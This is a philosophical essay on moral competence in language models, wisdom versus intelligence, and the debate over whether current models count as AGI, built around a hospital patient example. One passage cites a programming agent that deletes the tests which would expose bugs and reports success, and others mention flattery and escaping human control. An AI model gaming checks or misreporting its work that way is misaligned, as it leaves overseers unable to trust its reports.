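These biases probably don't come from indifference. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely cause. A model without it presumably cares no more about nurses than a chatbot does, so if indifference caused the biases, both kinds of model should show them.

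Problems like this are one reason to examine how a model reaches an answer as well as whether the answer is acceptable. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them "based on morally relevant considerations"). A model that gave the right advice about Mrs Hale only because the question happened to invite a "no" would have performed well without showing moral competence.

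Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing for moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes one, the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Another is that the right answer can depend on many moral and non-moral considerations, so a single good answer doesn't show which of them the model used. The third is that moral views differ across the world, and the same model may serve people whose views are incompatible.

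They recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to expose a false appearance of competence, with confirmatory tests, which look for evidence of real competence. A hospital could confirm that the assistant becomes more doubtful about Mrs Hale's refusal when the notes say she expects her foot to heal by itself. It could then try to mislead the assistant by changing her accent, her son's job or the wording of the question, none of which should affect the advice. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where a co-author of the paper works, cites decisions about who receives a donated organ as an example of a task that calls for such evidence. Nobody can test every case in advance, and a system that responds to the right considerations is more likely to handle the untested ones well.

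Moral competence in this sense doesn't require the system to care. A lift door that reopens when it touches someone's arm responds to a morally relevant fact, but nobody thinks the arm matters to the door. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. The tests that Haas and colleagues propose couldn't confirm or refute this, because they could show that a patient's fear changed a model's advice but not that it mattered to the model.

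People don't always act on their moral judgements either. Hare described a boy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. When the teacher said that hitting him was rude, the boy cheerfully agreed. Hare thought the boy had used "rude" without disapproving of what he did. Putnam answers that the boy may have thought rudeness was bad but that his classmate deserved it. He also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that boredom or despair can stop people from wanting what they judge to be good. If she is right, a sincere judgement doesn't always have to move someone, but a bored person has usually cared about something before. The experiments suggest that systems with no obvious history of caring can predict many verdicts and produce many good reasons, but they don't show whether such a system could judge as well as a good doctor.

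### Is wisdom only more intelligence?

A system can also give good advice about how to pursue a goal it should have questioned. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) uses "wisdom" for the ability to question a goal and "intelligence" for the ability to pursue one. A wise machine in this sense would have to establish, before acting, how far ahead it was looking, whose interests it was counting and which losses would be irreversible, but it wouldn't have to be virtuous or conscious.

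One of his examples is a patient who takes painkillers for a bad back while the injury behind the pain gets worse. Another is a programming agent told to clean up a codebase. It deletes inconvenient files, including the tests that would have revealed bugs, and reports success.

Chang considers the objection, which he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, that wisdom is just what a sufficiently intelligent system would do. On this view, such a system would look further ahead and avoid permanent losses because doing so helps it achieve almost any goal. Chang answers that getting better at pursuing a goal doesn't by itself lead a system to question that goal, and he cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in support. He adds that language models have become far more capable in three years but still flatter their users and make things up.

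His examples fit the objection better than they fit his answer. The patient presumably wants a healthy back and has chosen a poor way to get one. The person who asked for tidy code didn't want the tests deleted, and a more intelligent agent would probably have known that. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle the matter either, because it defines intelligence as skill at reaching given goals, and his opponents can reject that definition.

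His social media example is better. A company may design its app to keep people looking at the screen for as long as possible. It may predict the app's effect on teenagers' health quite accurately and still leave that effect out of its calculations. Better predictions wouldn't change the company's plan unless it started to give weight to the teenagers' health, and whether to do that is a question of whose interests matter.

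Chang proposes a separate layer of software that would check a system's goals before it acted and refer hard cases to people. The people in charge would set and revise the layer's values. This could improve a system's decisions even if nothing mattered to the system, much as a surgical checklist prevents mistakes although it values nothing. But the layer might not help much with Mrs Hale's case. An amputation and her death would both be permanent, so checking whether a loss is permanent doesn't show which one to risk. The layer would probably send her case back to the doctor. Chang leaves testing the design to later work.

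### A Mencian test

The philosopher Bai Tongdong of Fudan University in Shanghai also thinks that AI tests leave out the choice of goals. As City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* summarises his view, AlphaGo mastered Go but never decided that Go was worth playing. He suggests something like a "Mencian test", after the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who made compassion central to his account of human beings. Bai asks whether a machine that recognised suffering and gave a perfect compassionate response would have moral intelligence or only a very convincing simulation of it.

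Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and not because they hoped to please the child's parents or win the neighbours' praise. His example raises a doubt about chatbots, because developers train them partly by rewarding answers that people like. But this training doesn't prove that a system is seeking approval, since parents also praise their children for being kind, and some of those children are later kind when nobody is watching.

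We could partly test this by putting approval and compassion in conflict. Suppose a hospital manager tells the assistant that he needs Mrs Hale's bed by noon and would appreciate a short note saying she is fit to leave. If the assistant answers that she is frightened and still needs someone to talk to her, it isn't simply trying to please him. That wouldn't show that it felt pity, but Mencius had no independent test for pity either and relied on his readers to recognise it in themselves.

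A machine that passed might still be the wrong one to make the decision. Tasioulas thinks that accuracy may be all-important in a cancer diagnosis, so we may not mind whether a person or a program makes it. A criminal sentence is different, because we also want it to come from a fellow human being who has to answer for it. Mrs Hale may not mind if a program identified the gangrene in her foot, but she may want a person to tell her that she can go home to die, because a person will have to live with having said it.

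## Do these arguments set limits on artificial general intelligence?

Some arguments about meaning and value imply that machines will fail at certain tasks, while others imply only that a machine would lack something even if it succeeded at all of them. For example, Mrs Hale may want a person to tell her that she can go home to die, but that doesn't show that a machine would tell her badly. This difference matters more now that several people claim AGI already exists.

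### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that current language models are AGI. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

They don't think general intelligence has a sharp boundary, so they reason from clear cases. People have it and a pocket calculator doesn't, although the calculator is much better at arithmetic. They think a generally intelligent system needs both breadth (abilities in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either, and they don't require the system to work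 as a human brain does.

Chen and colleagues then infer intelligence from behaviour. They think we should judge whether machines understand as we judge other people, without looking inside their heads. In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the expert tier, and that we shouldn't demand the superhuman tier from machines because few people reach it.

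They also answer several objections. Language models mostly act only when asked, but so did the Oracle of Delphi, and we would call an oracle intelligent if its answers were always accurate. Models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if it contacted us only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, which made him no less intelligent. Models need far more examples than children do, but someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who takes one.

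The oracle makes it plausible that something could be intelligent without setting its own goals. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, so an oracle couldn't be AGI in that sense, however good its answers. The chess example conflicts with Chollet's definition, under which the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal. Hawking is a poor example of intelligence without a body, because he could see and hear, and he had walked and used his hands for years before he became ill.

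### Does the definition change during the argument?

Philosophers raised a related problem in comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuse critics of a bias towards humans for mentioning human tasks that involve movement. Will Conner added that the radio example shows only that a disembodied alien could be intelligent, whereas the argument needs it to be generally intelligent. If an alien sent us only proofs about prime numbers, we would call it intelligent without knowing whether it could do anything else.

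Chen and colleagues could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to say what makes a task cognitive, which isn't always obvious. A nurse who presses on Mrs Hale's foot to find where the numbness begins is using her hands and making a diagnosis at the same time. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, notes that people often use "cognitive" to mean "requiring intelligence", which would make it circular to define intelligence by cognitive tasks.

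*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues' commentary switches between "general intelligence", "AGI" and "human-level intelligence". Human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so machines may have it in one sense but not in another. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complains that the commentary sets a low bar where this suits its argument. Chen and colleagues don't expect a model to match both the best number theorists and the best physicists, because no person does, but no person has a model's memory or access to data either.

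These are good objections to the argument as it stands, but they don't refute the narrower claim that the leading models perform at an expert level on many tasks that people do by reading and writing. Whether that makes them AGI depends on the definition of AGI, which people disagree about.

### Similar answers from different processes

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism. The argument seems closer to behaviourism, because a functionalist would also want to know how a machine produced its answers. Several critics say the argument leaves this out.

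*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is Marcus's longer version of a reply he published in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They say that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of settings, including unfamiliar ones, and that later definitions weakened it to success on benchmarks or at economically useful work. Like Maudlin, they argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons also succeeded with new photographs, but this didn't show that they could reason about people.

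Quattrociocchi and others also compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to answer confidently.

This is better evidence than the pigeons because it shows something the models did badly. A model that is confident without good evidence will sometimes be confidently wrong, and a benchmark could measure how often. But if developers trained a model to withhold judgment when people do, this evidence against its intelligence would disappear. The critics would then need to find another failure, or a reason to object to the process even when it worked.

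Marcus and his colleagues also cite an economist's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about AI's abilities, because even a very capable system adds nothing to a country's output until people put it to work.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that statistical token prediction is a sufficient explanation of what language models do, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent, whereas we have no such alternative explanation for people. Vannacci allows that AGI may be possible, but says that to establish it we would need evidence that a system's known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

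"It predicts tokens" describes a model's output and its training, but doesn't explain how the model works out that 3² − 2 is 7. Vannacci's condition would also be odd if we applied it to living things. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the firing of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Vannacci could exempt people because we got the concept of intelligence from them, but that reason wouldn't exempt an alien whose brain we understood completely.

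Feser goes further and thinks that no performance could show that a computer is intelligent. In his view, intelligence is essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However good their tricks become, we know they aren't doing real magic, because they use sleight of hand and illusion. Like Searle, he thinks computers respond to the form of symbols and not to their meaning, so improving a program only makes it better at imitating intelligence.

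The comparison works because real magic would have to be more than sleight of hand. It is less clear that real reasoning has to be more than a physical process. Neurons respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings, and people still reason. Feser could answer that human thought isn't wholly physical, but his argument would then depend on that claim, which is much more controversial.

His argument also sets no limit on what machines will be able to do. He expects programs to reveal their lack of understanding through mistakes, but admits that more data or better algorithms might prevent them. If so, the imitation could keep improving until it did everything Chen and colleagues ask for.

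### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that AGI had arrived. On 10 September, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reported that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

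The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, and said that none of these tests was generally accepted. Some of the results are impressive. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects at the frontier of human knowledge. According to a commenter on Leiter Reports, the models in the 2025 paper that introduced it scored between 2% and 14%. Astra scored 57.2%, though it could use tools. Chen and colleagues have a point in criticising sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at the next task.

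The AGI Society also warns against adding together the abilities of different systems. A hospital may be able to treat almost any disease without employing a single doctor who can. For example, in the same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations for fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it.

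Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They had said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. One can disagree with their choice of tasks, but they stated what would change their minds. Without a definition of AGI, we can't tell whether Brockman and Huang were right or what evidence would show that they were.

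### Can a program be general without a definite goal?

Some critics think AGI is impossible, so they don't need to examine Astra's results. *Kann KI denken?*, a report in the Austrian newspaper *Kurier*, describes a debate between the philosophers Tim Crane and Simon Rippon. Crane argued that a computer program always needs a defined goal and that general intelligence has none, because it can't be reduced to any single task, so there could be no program for it. In *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence*, he adds that no theory can make the concept of intelligence precise.

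Rippon replied that developers no longer program systems step by step. They can train a system by reinforcement learning, in which feedback on its behaviour makes some actions more likely than others. In his view, we don't need an exact definition of intelligence if we can recognise intelligent behaviour.

Crane is right that someone has to give the computer exact instructions, but a precise training goal can produce abilities that nobody specified. For example, language models learned to translate letters and diagnose rashes, although the exact formula for training them to predict text includes nothing about either task.

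Rippon's answer still needs goals, because reinforcement learning needs a reward. But the reward can come from people who recognise a good answer without being able to define one. A comedian, for example, can learn from an audience's laughter even if nobody can define "funny". Crane might object that the system's goal is then only to please its audience, which isn't general intelligence. But pursuing a single goal can still produce broad ability, as when a pupil who studies only to please her parents becomes good at many subjects.

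If Crane is right that intelligence isn't a single thing, no machine will have it in the way that a metal has a melting point. But a machine might still be able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can.

### Can anyone model a complex system?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (not Brian Cantwell Smith) base their argument on mathematics. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the case they first made in a 2022 book. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. People and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep changing, exchange energy with their environment and behave differently in different contexts. They say nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of such a system, so no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

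The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith use the physicist Ole Peters's example of a process that isn't ergodic. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, the multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with, a loss of about 5% a round. Over time, almost every player loses nearly everything, while a few win enough to keep the average rising.

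A learning program faces a similar difficulty. Developers adjust it to make few errors on past examples. Its error rate on those examples is a reliable guide to its future error rate only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common as before. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, so good results in training do not guarantee good results later.

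But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the program will fail. Doctors who qualified in 1995 had no guarantee that they could treat a disease that appeared in 2020, but many did. Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains are physical and that human brains respond well to unfamiliar situations, which is what they call intelligence. So a physical system can cope with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it, and they need to explain why a computer couldn't. A program might follow rules for noticing its mistakes and trying something else, and those rules wouldn't have to describe everything that could go wrong.

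Some opponents of Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer could in principle simulate a brain particle by particle. The two answer that this would require the equations and starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody can obtain. That seems right. They add that even a perfect simulation couldn't predict an open environment. But the intelligent person whose brain it copied couldn't predict one either, so this limit doesn't show that the simulation would lack intelligence.

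In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport objected that their book showed only that AGI was practically impossible with current mathematical techniques. He argued that better techniques might appear, and that a machine might not need a perfect model of human thought. The 2026 paper partly concedes the first point by saying that simulating a brain could be possible in principle, even though the necessary models are unobtainable in practice. The second point is more damaging, since a satnav can find a good route without a model of a taxi driver's brain.

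Landgrebe and Smith also cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 programming problems that a strong model had often failed to solve. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions, probably because these had been in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests don't show that AGI is impossible, but they predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences missing from their training. Astra's success on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games counts somewhat against this prediction.

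### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, claims to prove formally that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. It calls any systems companies build in the near future "decoys" at best. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), the theorem is that learning even an approximate model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard unless we make additional assumptions about the class of models.

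A fast method that always solved one NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of others, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. Trying every possibility takes too long for all but small problems. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10^30 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years.

But NP-hard problems can have easy cases. Drawing up school timetables without clashes is NP-hard in general, but schools still manage to make them. The theorem therefore limits AI only if learning human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

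Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that machine learning can't produce AGI. Their introduction describes a learner that receives pairs of situations and human behaviour, but their proof lets the pairs come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. That includes behaviour no person would produce, such as answering every question with a code designed to look random. Human behaviour has patterns that a learner can use. For example, people who want to help a stranger find the station usually point towards it.

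Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that nobody has proved that these patterns make the problem easy enough. Guerzhoy agrees that he hasn't proved AGI possible. But to prove it impossible, someone would have to describe what human behaviour is like and show that behaviour of that kind is too hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks there are fundamental barriers to such a proof. A theorem about imitating human cognition might also not apply to a machine that did the same tasks in another way.

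### What each definition requires

The arguments about meaning and value rule out different things under different definitions of "AGI". The table shows what four kinds of definition require. In it, "as an ability" means that a system must be able to handle new cases, whatever else understanding may involve.

| Definition of AGI | Understanding | Answerability to norms | Concern | Good evaluation |
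|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic work | As an ability | No | No | In part |
| Breadth of abilities | As an ability | No | No | Only if the tests include it |
| Efficient learning | As an ability | No | Disputed | No |
| A mind like ours | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work." This work constantly brings new cases, such as a letter that nobody has translated before, so a system needs understanding as an ability. A notary must answer for the documents she certifies, but a system could meet the definition without doing a notary's job because the charter says "most" work. Customers can get good results from a system to which nothing matters. Some jobs involve evaluation, as when a nurse decides which patient to see first, but employers may pay for decisions they like even when those decisions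 aren't good.

*A Definition of AGI* defines general intelligence by breadth. Under this kind of definition, a system has to answer unfamiliar questions, but nobody has to be able to hold it to its answers, and the answers needn't matter to it. Evaluation counts only if test designers include it. Chen and colleagues count practical reasoning among the abilities that make up breadth, and a test of it could include a case like Mrs Hale's.

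Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills comes closest to measuring understanding as an ability, because memorised answers are little help with an unfamiliar task. It also avoids an easy argument that AGI is impossible. The Hinternet's *AGI is impossible* assumed that an AGI must be able to perform any intellectual task a person can. Its writer later decided that defenders of AGI should require only that it could learn any such task, so it wouldn't need to know the Karakalpak language already.

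An efficient learner needs some standard of success, but it doesn't have to be accountable to anyone when it fails. It may have to work out the goal of a game, but not whether the game is worth playing. Whether it needs concern is disputed, because Jaeger and Roli think only something with needs of its own can find what is relevant in an open situation. If they are right, a machine without concern would learn efficiently only where someone had already defined the problem.

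Feser's definition requires a mind that forms concepts and reasons with them, so it demands a grasp of what symbols mean as well as the ability to deal with new cases. Brandom's followers would add answerability, because they think meaning something involves committing oneself to it, but critics of that view wouldn't. Haugeland would add concern, which Feser's definition doesn't mention. None of these definitions requires good evaluation. The Nazi mathematician Teichmüller, for example, had a mind like ours but judged terribly.

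### Capability and harm

If Searle and Feser are right, computers can't have minds like ours by running programs, but they may still be able to do most paid work. An argument about meaning or concern implies a limit on what a system can do only if some task requires meaning or concern. Searle doesn't identify such a task in his Chinese Room argument, because he stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Haugeland and Jaeger claim that some tasks need concern, so a machine that did those tasks without it would be evidence against their claim.

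Landgrebe and Smith, in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, say that language models don't understand their prompts or responses and only compute the most likely output. Even if that is true, we can't infer from it which outputs the models can't compute. Their argument about complex systems is meant to establish a limit on what models can output, and it doesn't depend on whether models understand anything.

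A system can also be dangerous without being an AGI under any of the four definitions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to be superhuman in some fields and worse than people in others. Such a system could be better than anyone at breaking into computers without ever matching an educated adult in every field. So even if AGI is impossible, that alone wouldn't justify the subtitle of Landgrebe and Smith's book, *AI without Fear*.

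In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a commenter asked the writer to set aside the word "intelligence" and name a capability that machines would need to cause human extinction but had no chance of having by 2043. The writer replied, rightly, that arguing over meanings is substantive. But the commenter's question is more useful for predicting harm. For example, the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals in 2017, and people could know it was capable of this without deciding whether it was intelligent.

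Müller and Cannon doubt that a purely instrumental intelligence could escape human control. To settle that, we would have to know which abilities it lacked. Even under human control, it could do harm if people misused it or trusted it too much.

Lack of concern could make some accidents more likely. A tired registrar about to put the wrong patient on the operating list may stop because the thought of the mistake horrifies her. A system without concern would need something else to make it check. If the hospital lets the assistant update the list and it wrongly records that Mrs Hale has consented to the amputation, the surgeon will understand the entry and may act on it, even if the assistant means nothing by "consented".
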